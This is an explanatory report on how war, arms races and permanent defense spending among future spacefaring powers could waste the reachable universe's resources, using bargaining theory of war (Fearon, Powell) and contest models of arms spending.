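# War, arms races and permanent defense spending among spacefaring powers: how much of the future they could waste

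## What counts as wasting the resources of space on conflict?

Conflict wastes the resources of space when rival powers burn, wreck, lock away or misuse matter and energy because they are fighting or fear they may have to. The rivals could be human states, AI systems, or civilizations that began around other stars. This has not happened yet, so writers on the subject reason from physics, economic theory and the record of war on Earth. Their answers differ widely, partly because they do not all count the same losses.

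### What there is to lose

The resources that conflict could waste make up the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing sent from Earth today can ever reach anything beyond a distance called the cosmic event horizon. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These figures assume the standard cosmological model and are upper limits on what could be reached. Ships that cruise at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that it may also be useless.

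A galaxy-scale civilization uses the energy of a whole galaxy. It is type III on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilizations by their power supply. Ord gives the Milky Way's power as about 4×10³⁷ watts, compared with the 12 trillion watts (1.2×10¹³) that humanity controls today.

Any power that holds part of this stock has to reckon with others who may want it. It can rely on deterrence, which means keeping attackers away by making sure they would lose more than they could gain, usually by threatening retaliation. When two powers rely on deterrence and each adds weapons in response to the other, they are in an arms race, and both may end up with much larger arsenals and no more safety. The resources they use depend on the offense-defense balance, which compares how much it takes to seize or destroy something with how much it takes to protect it. A setting is defense-dominant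 if protection takes far fewer resources than attack.

Cities can be easy to destroy but very hard to conquer, though. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of nuclear weapons in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be. Nuclear weapons destroy and do not shield, but he calls them defense-dominant because even a far stronger state does not want to attack a country that can strike back with them.

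### Four losses

Conflict can eat into the endowment in four ways. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each takes a tenth of whatever the others leave.

| Loss | What happens | Left so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rush to settle | Powers burn matter and energy to arrive before their rivals | 90% |
| War | Fighting destroys resources or leaves them unusable | 81% |
| Arms | Powers hold weapons, shields and reserves that they never put to another use | 73% |
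| Safe but inefficient arrangements | Powers spread out, hide or duplicate things that would work better some other way | 66% |

Four successive losses of 10% leave about 66% of the total (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66), whatever order they come in. Four losses of 20% leave only 41%. If three losses stay at 10% and the fourth rises to 90%, about 7% is left, so the total loss can be large even if one part of it, such as military budgets, is small.

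A power's defensive overhead is the share of its resources that it permanently spends on, or gives up for, protection from attack. It includes both arms and safe arrangements, and comes to 19% in the example.

Multiplying like this assumes that the losses are independent, but they are not, because weapons may prevent war. If the tenth that goes into arms removed the war loss altogether, 73% of the endowment would survive instead of 66%. If disarming saved that tenth but raised the war loss to 30%, the figure would fall to 57%. Economists use contest models, in which each side's share of a prize depends on what both sides spend, to study how rivals choose their level of arms. A power might also deter attack by making war more destructive. MacAskill suggests that a defender might credibly threaten to destroy the value of its own star system if anyone attacked it. That deterrent would use few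 resources while it worked, but would destroy a great deal if it failed.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used "waste" to mean the loss from delay. Stars are already burning with nobody there to use the energy, and the paper estimated that each century's delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, an online discussion board, notes that later authors typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion instead. Loss through conflict is of this second kind, and it is much larger than the loss from delay. By Ord's figures, a year's delay shrinks the reachable universe by only about one part in 5 billion, and it takes 50 million years to lose 1%. By interpolation from his numbers, a permanent overhead of 10% wastes as much as a delay of roughly half a billion years. A lone civilization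 therefore has almost no physical reason to hurry, and any rush would come from rivalry.

### Why a share of a fixed stock is different

On Earth, military spending looks like a milder sort of loss. *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, a Scientific American opinion piece about MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, put preparations for war at over $2 trillion a year at the time. It argued that the money could go toward fighting poverty, pandemics and climate change, and complained that people who worry about the far future give war too little attention.

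That is a real cost, but a growing economy can make it up later. If an economy grows by 2% a year and spends a tenth of its output on its armed forces, and this spending does not slow growth, it will reach any given level of civilian output about five years later than it would with no military spending.

Once settlers have claimed everything within reach, further expansion can't make up for resources wasted on conflict. Wasting a tenth of 20 billion galaxies means permanently losing the use of 2 billion. Technology may still improve what people get from each star, but the total will be a tenth lower than it could have been.

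Conflict wastes the resources of space only when the loss is permanent. The energy that a fleet burns is gone, but the iron in a warship that never fired can be reused. Ord points out that stored energy may also become more useful with time, because the least energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. A joule saved for hundreds of billions of years might do up to a trillion times as much computing as a joule spent now, though he treats this as an upper bound, since there may be no hardware that works in such cold. Still, a power that stockpiled energy for defense and later felt safe enough to release it could have lost very little. The resources held in arms are lost entirely only if nobody ever feels safe enough to give the arms up.

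### A certain tenth, or a one-in-ten chance of everything

Suppose a power can either give up 10% of its resources forever for a perfect defense, or keep everything and run a 10% risk of losing it all. Either way, it keeps 90% on average. Whether the two options are equally bad depends on how value rises with resources.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of futures by gambles. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and near-term extinction is preferable to having the lesser future for certain. By this definition, permanently spending a tenth of the endowment on defense is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of near-term extinction only if value rises in proportion to resources, so that nine tenths of the endowment carries nine tenths of the value.

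Suppose instead that value levels off as more of the endowment is put to good use. For example, let value be *x*/(*x* + 0.01), where *x* is the share in good use. This curve climbs steeply at first and is nearly flat by the end, so going from all of the endowment to 90% of it lowers value by about 0.1%. A one-in-ten risk of losing everything still lowers expected value by 10%. Someone with this outlook should be willing to give up as much as 92% of the endowment to remove that risk, whereas someone who values resources in proportion should give up no more than 10%. People whose value levels off therefore have more reason to build heavy defenses, and they lose less value by diverting resources to them.

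Total utilitarians, who take the value of a population to be the sum of the wellbeing in it, hold the proportional view. Bostrom argues that other people also have reason to care about cosmic waste if they think some significant part of what is good keeps adding up as the number of lives grows, and if they do not discount the future too heavily.

The view that value levels off is closer to common sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond it, without war or needless suffering, and grant that many would call this about as good as things need to get. They also admit that the proportional view can look fanatical, because anyone who holds it must prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of that utopia.

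They still reject the common-sense view, and they argue by cases. Suppose value levels off for the universe as a whole. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so ours adds only a tiny amount to the total, and over so small a range a smooth value curve is almost straight. In practice, then, someone who holds this view ends up agreeing with the proportional view.

If value instead levels off in the difference that our own civilization makes, the result depends on how good and bad are added up. If they count separately, each with its own ceiling, a civilization spread across every reachable star can lose more than half of the achievable value through a single star system's worth of bad things. Oddly, military overhead would then waste almost no value, while the suffering in one small war could matter enormously. If good and bad cancel before value levels off, large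 losses of every kind become tolerable. But a slight shift in the balance can then take a huge future from worthless to nearly ideal, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

This makes levelling off awkward to state precisely but hardly refutes it, and people do not usually give up a strong conviction because its formal versions have defects. How many future powers would hold each view is a separate question. In a later essay of the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that cosmic-scale values are very unusual today. They expect them to become more common in an advanced society, because long reflection may lead people to them and because the very rich may turn to whichever of their wants are slowest to be satisfied. The mix matters for conflict because a group content with the Milky Way and a group that wants every other galaxy could both get nearly all they want, while two groups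 that each want everything, for different purposes, have much less to offer one another.

### One error can lose most of the value

So far this section has considered only how many resources are left to use, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are more concerned with how they are used. Their main claim is that a single mistake, which citizens might not even notice, can lose most of the value of a future that goes well in every other respect. A rich and peaceful civilization might treat digital minds as property, or fill the galaxies with beings whose lives rest on a wrong idea of wellbeing. It might also let whoever arrives first keep whatever they find, leaving almost everything to very few owners.

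To illustrate this, they use a toy model in which value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score 0.034 or less. They compare this to a person whose life is going well apart from chronic pain, which can spoil most of the rest.

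The four losses to conflict combine in the same way, and they multiply with everything else that affects the future's value. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we survive, the future achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would then be worth as much as removing the entire risk of extinction. A permanent loss of one fifth to conflict would reduce 12.5% to 10%. Anyone who accepts these figures and values resources in proportion to their quantity should therefore consider that loss as bad as a one-in-five chance of extinction.

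Factors that run from 0 to 1 leave out futures worse than nothing, and conflict is one of the likelier ways to end up in such a future. A power can threaten to create something its rival abhors, and then carry out the threat. MacAskill works through a case in which 1% of all resources goes into carrying out the worst kind of threats. This takes only two percentage points off the value of the future if good and bad weigh equally, but it makes the future worse than extinction if bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones.

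A low score on this scale can also make a future sound worse than it is. A participant in the EA Forum's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow, since our own world with all the harm removed might score no higher.

For anyone who values resources in proportion to their amount, the main question is whether conflict takes a few percent of the endowment or most of it. If the rush, the wars, the arms and the safe arrangements each took 1%, conflict would take about 4% in total, which would matter less than many of the moral errors that worry Moorhouse and MacAskill. If any one of the four took 90%, little else about the future would matter as much.

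## Why do powers fight when a deal would leave both better off?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on something close to that result in advance and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that wars happen anyway. Much of the later formal work on the question starts from his model.

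### The deals that beat war

Suppose two powers, A and B, both want a cluster of galaxies worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, the war leaves A worse off by *a* and B by *b*, in the same units as the prize. On average A ends up with *p* − *a*, and B with 1 − *p* − *b*. Both sides would therefore rather accept any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which has width *a* + *b*.

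For example, suppose a cluster is worth 1, A would win it in a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up resources worth 0.1 on each side. War then gives A 0.5 on average and B 0.3, and destroys the other 0.2. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. If they divide the cluster 60:40, each side is 0.1 better off than if it had fought.

Fearon used this result against several familiar explanations of war. A state that expects to gain from war can expect to gain more from a deal that reflects its chances of winning. So it isn't enough to say, as political scientists often do, that wars happen because no government stands above states to prevent them, or because a state expects to gain more from fighting than it loses. To explain a war, one also has to show what stops the two sides from finding that deal or keeping to it.

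The model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage. In space, costs should be low even if a war would do great damage. Losing a fleet would be ruinous in a quarrel over one planet but negligible in a quarrel over a million galaxies, so the range of deals that both sides prefer to war may be very narrow. It would still exist, as long as both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize.

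### Bluffing

Each side knows things about itself that its rival does not, such as how good its weapons are or how much loss it is willing to bear. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, and B puts A's chance at only 0.4. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are fighting over, A will not settle for less than 0.7 of it and B will not settle for less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both.

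Two rational powers could settle a disagreement about who would win by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A power may win concessions by exaggerating its strength, and revealing how it plans to fight may ruin the plan. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew much better than the Russians how far Japan's army had improved. Announcing the improvement would not have persuaded the Russians, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

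War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A is unsure what war would cost B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1, measured as shares of what is in dispute. A can demand just under 0.7, which B will accept in either case, or just under 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. The bigger demand gives A about 0.74 on average (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, where 0.5 is A's payoff from war), so A makes it and runs a 40% risk of war.

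Asking B how much a war would harm it would not help, because B would claim that the harm would be small whatever the truth. Fearon proved that in a bargain of this kind, statements that B can make without sacrifice or risk don't change A's demand or the risk of war, provided that A doesn't choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined power would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, and these steps can themselves make war more likely. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders had already told their ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St. Petersburg, and they discounted the warning.

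Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that hidden information explains the start of a war better than its length. After a few years of fighting, each side should know what the other can do. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Wars between states are usually shorter, and the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Powell also pointed to the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Fearon noted that if hidden strength were a common cause of war, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that they were more likely to lose, but he knew of no clear case of this.

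### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon's simplest case is two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce.

A large advantage in striking first creates the same difficulty. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, but A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 0.65 of the prize to stay peaceful and B needs at least 0.45, for a total of 1.1, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this often starts wars by itself, since the rivals of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought first-strike advantages were more likely to shrink the bargaining range and so make other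 problems harder to solve.

He thought the more common case was preventive war, in which a power attacks because it expects to become weaker. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 later, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing by fighting at either time. Fighting now gives A 0.6. If A waits, the deals that both sides prefer to war will give it between 0.2 and 0.4. B would promise A 0.65 forever, since that leaves B with 0.35 and a war today would leave it with only 0.2. But once B is strong, it could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 0.35. A knows this, so it attacks now. B could offer A everything until power shifts, but that period is too short to make up for A's smaller share afterwards.

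Here A fears having to accept a worse peace later, even if nobody ever attacks it. Fearon read part of the July crisis this way. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans without fighting. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise.

Powell gave a general condition. Fighting breaks out if the shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what is left of the prize after each side has taken what it could get by fighting. In the example the shift is 0.4 and the surplus is 0.2. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize for good, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a patient power will attack when

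Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A war that destroys a tenth of the prize becomes attractive to the declining side if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys a fifth, the rise has to be more than 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. A shift in power is therefore less likely to start a war when the war would be very destructive.

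It also matters whether the damage lasts. Fearon treats war as a one-time loss, which a very patient power can ignore because it is negligible next to a permanent share of the prize, so almost any expected decline is a reason to attack. Powell thought it more natural to assume that fighting permanently destroys part of the benefits. His version better suits a fixed stock of matter and energy. But if the weapons are small compared with the galaxies at stake, the destroyed share, *d*, could be tiny, and the two versions would then give nearly the same result.

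Factions that settle space at different speeds would face this kind of shift. The volume a faction can settle grows with the cube of its speed. Suppose two factions start out equal, surrounded by open space, and one expands its frontier 20% faster. It will eventually hold about 1.7 times as much as the other, or 63% of the total. If the chance of winning a war matches the share of resources, the faster faction's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.63. By Powell's condition, if this shift happened all at once, the slower faction would do better to attack early as long as war destroyed less than about 12% of the prize. The shift would be much smaller if both expanded at close to the speed of light, which neither could exceed.

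Real expansion would be gradual, which makes war easier to avoid. If the balance of power moves only a little between rounds of bargaining, the faster-growing faction can buy off the slower one with a series of concessions, each of which it has reason to honor at the time. Across interstellar distances, though, rounds could be thousands of years apart, with both sides growing in the meantime. Even a slow shift in power might then be large by the next round.

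The faster faction could also agree to slow down. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux showed in a model without hidden information that shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can bargain over the sources of their power. States have done this by creating demilitarized zones and giving up weapons programs. Fearon noted that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Chadefaux concluded that when a shift in power does lead to war, negotiating over power must have been impossible or too burdensome. Factions in space would need some way to check that a rival light years away had slowed down.

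Sometimes the disputed thing is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. According to Powell, later work by Fearon showed that conceding territory does not lead to war if strength changes smoothly with territory, because the two sides can adjust step by step. The risk of war comes from places such as mountain passes, where one small concession greatly changes the odds of winning. For war to result, in Powell's account, that change must be at least as large as the shift in power that would cause a preventive war.

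### Things that cannot be divided

A deal may also fail because the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but found it the least convincing, because most disputes cover several issues, states can pay each other to give way, and where only two outcomes are possible they could draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

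Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B cannot divide their cluster, and A would win a war with probability 0.6. They could hold a lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6. On average A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, which is 0.1 more for each than they would get from war. But the loser can still go to war. Similarly, arbitration in a contract dispute saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

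Stars and galaxies are easy to divide, so indivisible stakes should matter less as a cause of war in space than they have on Earth. Moral aims could be an exception. A power that wants a practice to stop everywhere doesn't get what it wants by stopping it in 60% of the galaxies, though it might accept money or territory in return for tolerating it in the others.

### Leaders, misjudgment and pride

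So far each power has acted like one sensible person who suffers the losses from its own wars. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses, although he thought them very important in practice. Powell modelled a related case. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A as a whole should accept any peaceful share above 0.48, and B should be willing to concede up to 0.68. But suppose that whichever faction governs A keeps 80% of what A holds and leaves 20% to the other. The faction in power has an even chance of staying there in peace, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. In peace it can expect half of A's share. From a war it can expect 74% of A's expected 0.48, or about 0.355. It therefore rejects any peaceful share below 0.71. B won't give that much, so A goes to war although a deal would have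 left both powers better off. The other faction would gain from peace and might promise to share the gains, but nobody could hold it to that promise after it took office. Powell adds that a power may also attack because one war looks cheaper than arming forever.

Leaders also misjudge their chances of winning. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, traced over-optimism about victory to national moods that have little to do with the facts. Military experts with identical information may also reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. Fearon suspected that such mistakes explain disagreements about strength better than secret information does.

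Some leaders want the fight, or the glory it brings, but Fearon's argument assumes that nobody enjoys war for its own sake. If a power earns its rank by winning battles, a treaty that hands over the same territory is a poor substitute, and there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war.

### Which cause matters most?

In *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, Lebow (2013) classified the motives of the states that started 94 wars since 1648, all involving great or rising powers. Standing, meaning a state's rank among others, was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of the wars. Security was a motive in 19, revenge in 11 and material interests in only 8. The numbers add up to more than 94 because some wars had several motives.

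The counts rest on one scholar's reading of historians and documents, and motives are hard to establish. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) says he tried to err against his own thesis. For instance, he gave security equal weight with standing in the First World War, although he believed that standing came first. He goes too far in concluding that the record offers no support for rationalist theories of war, because a motive does not explain why bargaining failed. A state that wants standing may still be able to get it by treaty. But his results count heavily against the idea that powers mostly fight over resources or out of fear of decline.

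Other scholars read some of the same wars differently. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Lebow found that none of the wars fought for security had anything to do with one power overtaking another.

A statistical study, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), tested the theory of preventive war without examining motives. It estimated how likely each state was to win a future war and found that states with improving prospects were attacked more often, as the theory predicts. Laboratory experiments also support the theory. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), commitment problems sharply increased the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. In a similar experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found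 that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars if the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. Laboratory volunteers have no generals or voters to answer to, so these experiments show that commitment problems can lead people to fight, but not how many real wars they have caused.

For rivals who have had a long time to study one another, the evidence suggests that the main danger is shifting power rather than bluffing. But the leaders Lebow studied may not have been bargaining over resources at all, which is a large reservation. Lebow argues that wars for wealth died out because people discovered, after Adam Smith, that trade and technology can increase the world's wealth, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. This is worrying because powers that had claimed every reachable galaxy would again face a fixed total of wealth.

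The model also has a more general weakness. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon conceded part of this. Rivals always have secrets and never have a government above them, so these facts cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Judging where war is more likely requires further details, such as how fast power is shifting and how much a war would cost, and nobody can supply these for civilizations that do not exist yet.

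### Would advanced civilizations go to war at all?

Anders Sandberg, who is writing a book about what civilizations could achieve within the laws of physics, said in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* that it was "a bit unclear" to him whether advanced civilizations would fight. He noted that scholars still disagree about whether war is rational and what motivates it. He thinks war is unlikely on some scales of distance and more likely on others.

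Sandberg sketches one motive for war that might survive. A civilization of radical negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, might live beside one that causes some suffering but believes it does more good than harm. The first would want to take resources away from the second even if it had no use for them, and Sandberg says it would make a very bad neighbor. In Fearon's terms there may still be a deal, in which the second civilization gives up the practices the first hates and keeps its stars. But the first would have to trust that promise for as long as the stars lasted, unless, perhaps, the two were AIs that could inspect each other's workings.

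## How much is spent on arms when nobody fights?

Powers that settle a dispute peacefully still need weapons, because the share each can demand depends on how it would fare in a war. In the simplest contest model economists use to study arms spending, two equal powers at peace spend half of their resources on arms, and ten powers spend nine tenths. Spending falls to a few percent if most of what a power owns is hard to seize.

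### Arms as a claim on a common pool

Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how much people spend on competing for government favors, made the basic formula popular. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas were among the economists who applied it to rivals that can either produce goods or take them by force. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version in which each power divides its resources between production and arms. Everything the powers produce goes into one pool. If two powers hold arms *G*₁ and *G*₂, the first one's share of the pool is

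*G*₁ᵗ / (*G*₁ᵗ + *G*₂ᵗ).

The exponent *t*, the decisiveness of the contest, determines how much an advantage in arms increases a power's share. A power with twice its rival's arms gets 59% of the pool if *t* is 0.5, 67% if *t* is 1, and 80% if *t* is 2.

The share can stand for either a power's chance of winning everything in a war or its portion of a peaceful settlement. Powers that are neutral about risk have the same reason to arm in both cases.

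Suppose *n* equal powers each have resources of 1, and each spends *g* on arms and the rest on production. Production then creates a pool of *n*(1 − *g*), and each power gets 1/*n* of it. Now one power moves a tiny amount, *e*, from production to arms.

- Its share rises by *t* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*) × *e*/*g*. Multiplying by the pool gives a gain of *t*(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *g*)*e*/*g*.
- The pool shrinks by *e*, and the power bears 1/*n* of that, a loss of *e*/*n*.

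Each power keeps adding arms until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives *t*(*n* − 1)(1 − *g*)/*g* = 1, and therefore

*g* = *t*(*n* − 1) / (1 + *t*(*n* − 1)).

For two powers this is *t*/(1 + *t*), as Garfinkel and Skaperdas give it, and the version for *n* powers follows by the same steps. At *t* = 1, two powers spend half of their resources on arms, three spend two thirds and ten spend 90%. The share rises with the number of rivals because a power in a group of ten keeps only a tenth of what it produces, while a bigger arsenal lets it take from all nine others.

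The powers would all gain by cutting their arms together, since equal cuts leave the shares unchanged. Two powers without arms would each have twice as much to enjoy as they do when armed. But if neither had any arms, either could win the whole pool by building a single gun, so disarmament can't last in this model unless something enforces it.

Unequal powers do not waste much less than equal ones unless the gap between them is very wide. Suppose one has resources of 120, the other has 80, and *t* is 1. Each spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on arms because it gains more by taking than by producing. Once it has less than a third of the richer side's resources, it puts everything into arms, and the two no longer end up equal. In the same model, powers with resources of 99 and 1 spend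 9 and 1 on arms. A rival with 1% of the resources therefore causes a tenth of the total to be spent on arms, and it ends up with 9 of the remaining 90.

Higher productivity doesn't win a power a larger share of the pool either. If one of two otherwise equal powers is four times as productive as the other, it loses more by diverting resources to arms, so it buys half as many arms as its rival and gets only a third of the pool.

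These results depend on the ratio formula. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with an alternative in which success depends on the difference between two arsenals. Under the difference formula, an arsenal of 1,001 has as great an advantage over one of 1,000 as 2 has over 1, while under the ratio formula it has almost none. If two equal powers split a common pool by the difference formula, neither arms while both are poor enough, but above a certain level of wealth every additional unit of resources goes into arms. (This is an original calculation.) Very rich civilizations would then spend nearly everything on weapons. There is little evidence on which formula is closer to the truth, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data.

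### Wealth that rivals cannot seize

The assumption that everything goes into one pool is harsh. A state's neighbors do not gain access to its farms, factories and people whenever it lets its army shrink a little. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, study two sides that dispute only the insecure part of their combined output. The calculation below uses the same idea but is original to this report.

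Let each of two equal powers keep a fraction *s* of its own output whatever happens, so that only the rest goes into the pool. Moving one unit from production to arms now costs a power *s* of its own safe output and half of the 1 − *s* that would have gone into the pool, which comes to (1 + *s*)/2. The gain from taking a larger share is *t*(1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)/(2*g*). Setting gain equal to cost gives

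*g* = *t*(1 − *s*) / (*t*(1 − *s*) + 1 + *s*).

If nine tenths of output is out of reach and *t* is 1, arms take 5% of it all. For *n* powers at *t* = 1, the same steps give an arms share of (1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, which never exceeds 1 − *s*, the share that rivals could seize.

| Case | Two powers | Ten powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All output in the pool, *t* = 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
| All output in the pool, *t* = 1 | 50% | 90% |
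| Half out of reach, *t* = 1 | 25% | 45% |
| Nine tenths out of reach, *t* = 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 99% out of reach, *t* = 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

States at peace today spend far less than half of their output on arms. In these models, that could be because most wealth is hard to seize or because an advantage in arms is not very decisive. Budgets alone aren't enough to tell which, and the difference matters for space. If ten powers spent 9% because wealth was hard to seize, adding ten more would raise that share only a little. If they spent 9% only because an advantage in arms was not very decisive (*t* of about 0.01), adding ten more would raise it to about 16%.

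A small arms budget also doesn't prove that little is being lost. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two parties that can either produce goods together and then arm to claim a share, or each produce something inferior that nobody can take. At *t* = 1, arms use up half of what they produce together. If the inferior product is worth 60% as much as the joint one, both sides choose it and spend nothing on arms, but they still lose 40% of what they could have had.

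### What the simple contest leaves out

Powers in the basic model meet once, act alone and use their arms only to win a larger share.

Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly. A power that expects this to continue for a long time may hold back on arms because it knows the other side would respond by building more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say this could explain norms of lower military spending, but they add that in some other models a longer future gives each side more reason to arm.

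How rivals divide the pool also affects how much they arm. If both expect to divide it according to their chances of winning, they arm as heavily as if they expected to fight. If they instead give each side what it could get from a war and split equally what peace saves, arms matter less. For two powers, the share spent on arms becomes *t*(1 − *d*)/(1 + *t*(1 − *d*)), where *d* is the share of output that a war would destroy. At *t* = 1, spending falls from 50% to 33% if a war would destroy half of everything, and to 9% if it would destroy nine tenths. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats can reduce arming even when nobody has the authority to enforce them.

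Alliances should also reduce arms spending. If ten powers formed two blocs of five, and each bloc acted as one and shared its winnings without a quarrel, the formula would give 50% spent on arms instead of 90%. Allies do quarrel over the spoils, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that stable groups still reduce the overall severity of conflict. They also find that a single alliance of everyone is generally not the best arrangement when managing its internal disputes takes resources.

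The largest omission is probably deterrence by threat of retaliation. In a contest model, a power has to keep up with its rival's arms or lose part of its share. A power that relies on retaliation only has to ensure that enough of its weapons survive an attack to do unacceptable damage. If two equal powers could each guarantee that any war would destroy more than half of what they own between them, even a power certain to win would end up with less than it started with. Neither would gain from a larger arsenal, and spending could stay low as long as neither found a way to destroy the other's weapons first.

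### When peace costs more than war

The bargaining range exists because war destroys something that peace would preserve. The range can vanish if the powers have to arm to keep the peace. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that must repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks, but both keep paying for the arms that protect the peace.

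In the simplest case, two equal powers each spend a share *g* of their resources on arms forever. A war would destroy a share *d* of everything, and each power would have an even chance of taking what is left and never having to arm again. Each power keeps 1 − *g* of its resources in peace and would keep 1 − *d* on average by fighting, since the winner takes what is left of both powers' resources. They therefore prefer war when it would destroy a smaller share than permanent arming would use. If arms take 20% forever and a war would destroy 10%, each power can expect 90% of its resources from fighting and 80% from peace.

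In a costly peace like this, the powers avoid war only by arming, and over time the arms can use up more resources than a war would destroy. The argument's weakest assumption is that the winner of a war can disarm. A victor might still need arms to stop its own distant provinces from breaking away. If those arms took 10% of its resources, war would be the better choice only if it destroyed less than about 11% of resources, compared with 20% if the winner could disarm completely.

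Patience makes war more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that rational powers with no secrets from each other may fight because winning today brings a permanent advantage, while a peaceful settlement means sharing again tomorrow. In the two-period model in their 2006 chapter, powers that care about the second period half as much as the first prefer war in the first period if it would destroy less than about 14% of everything. If they care about both periods equally, the threshold is 20%. Extending the model to an endless future with very patient powers raises the threshold to a third, according to an original calculation for this report. Civilizations planning for billions of years would therefore have more reason to fight early than any state today.

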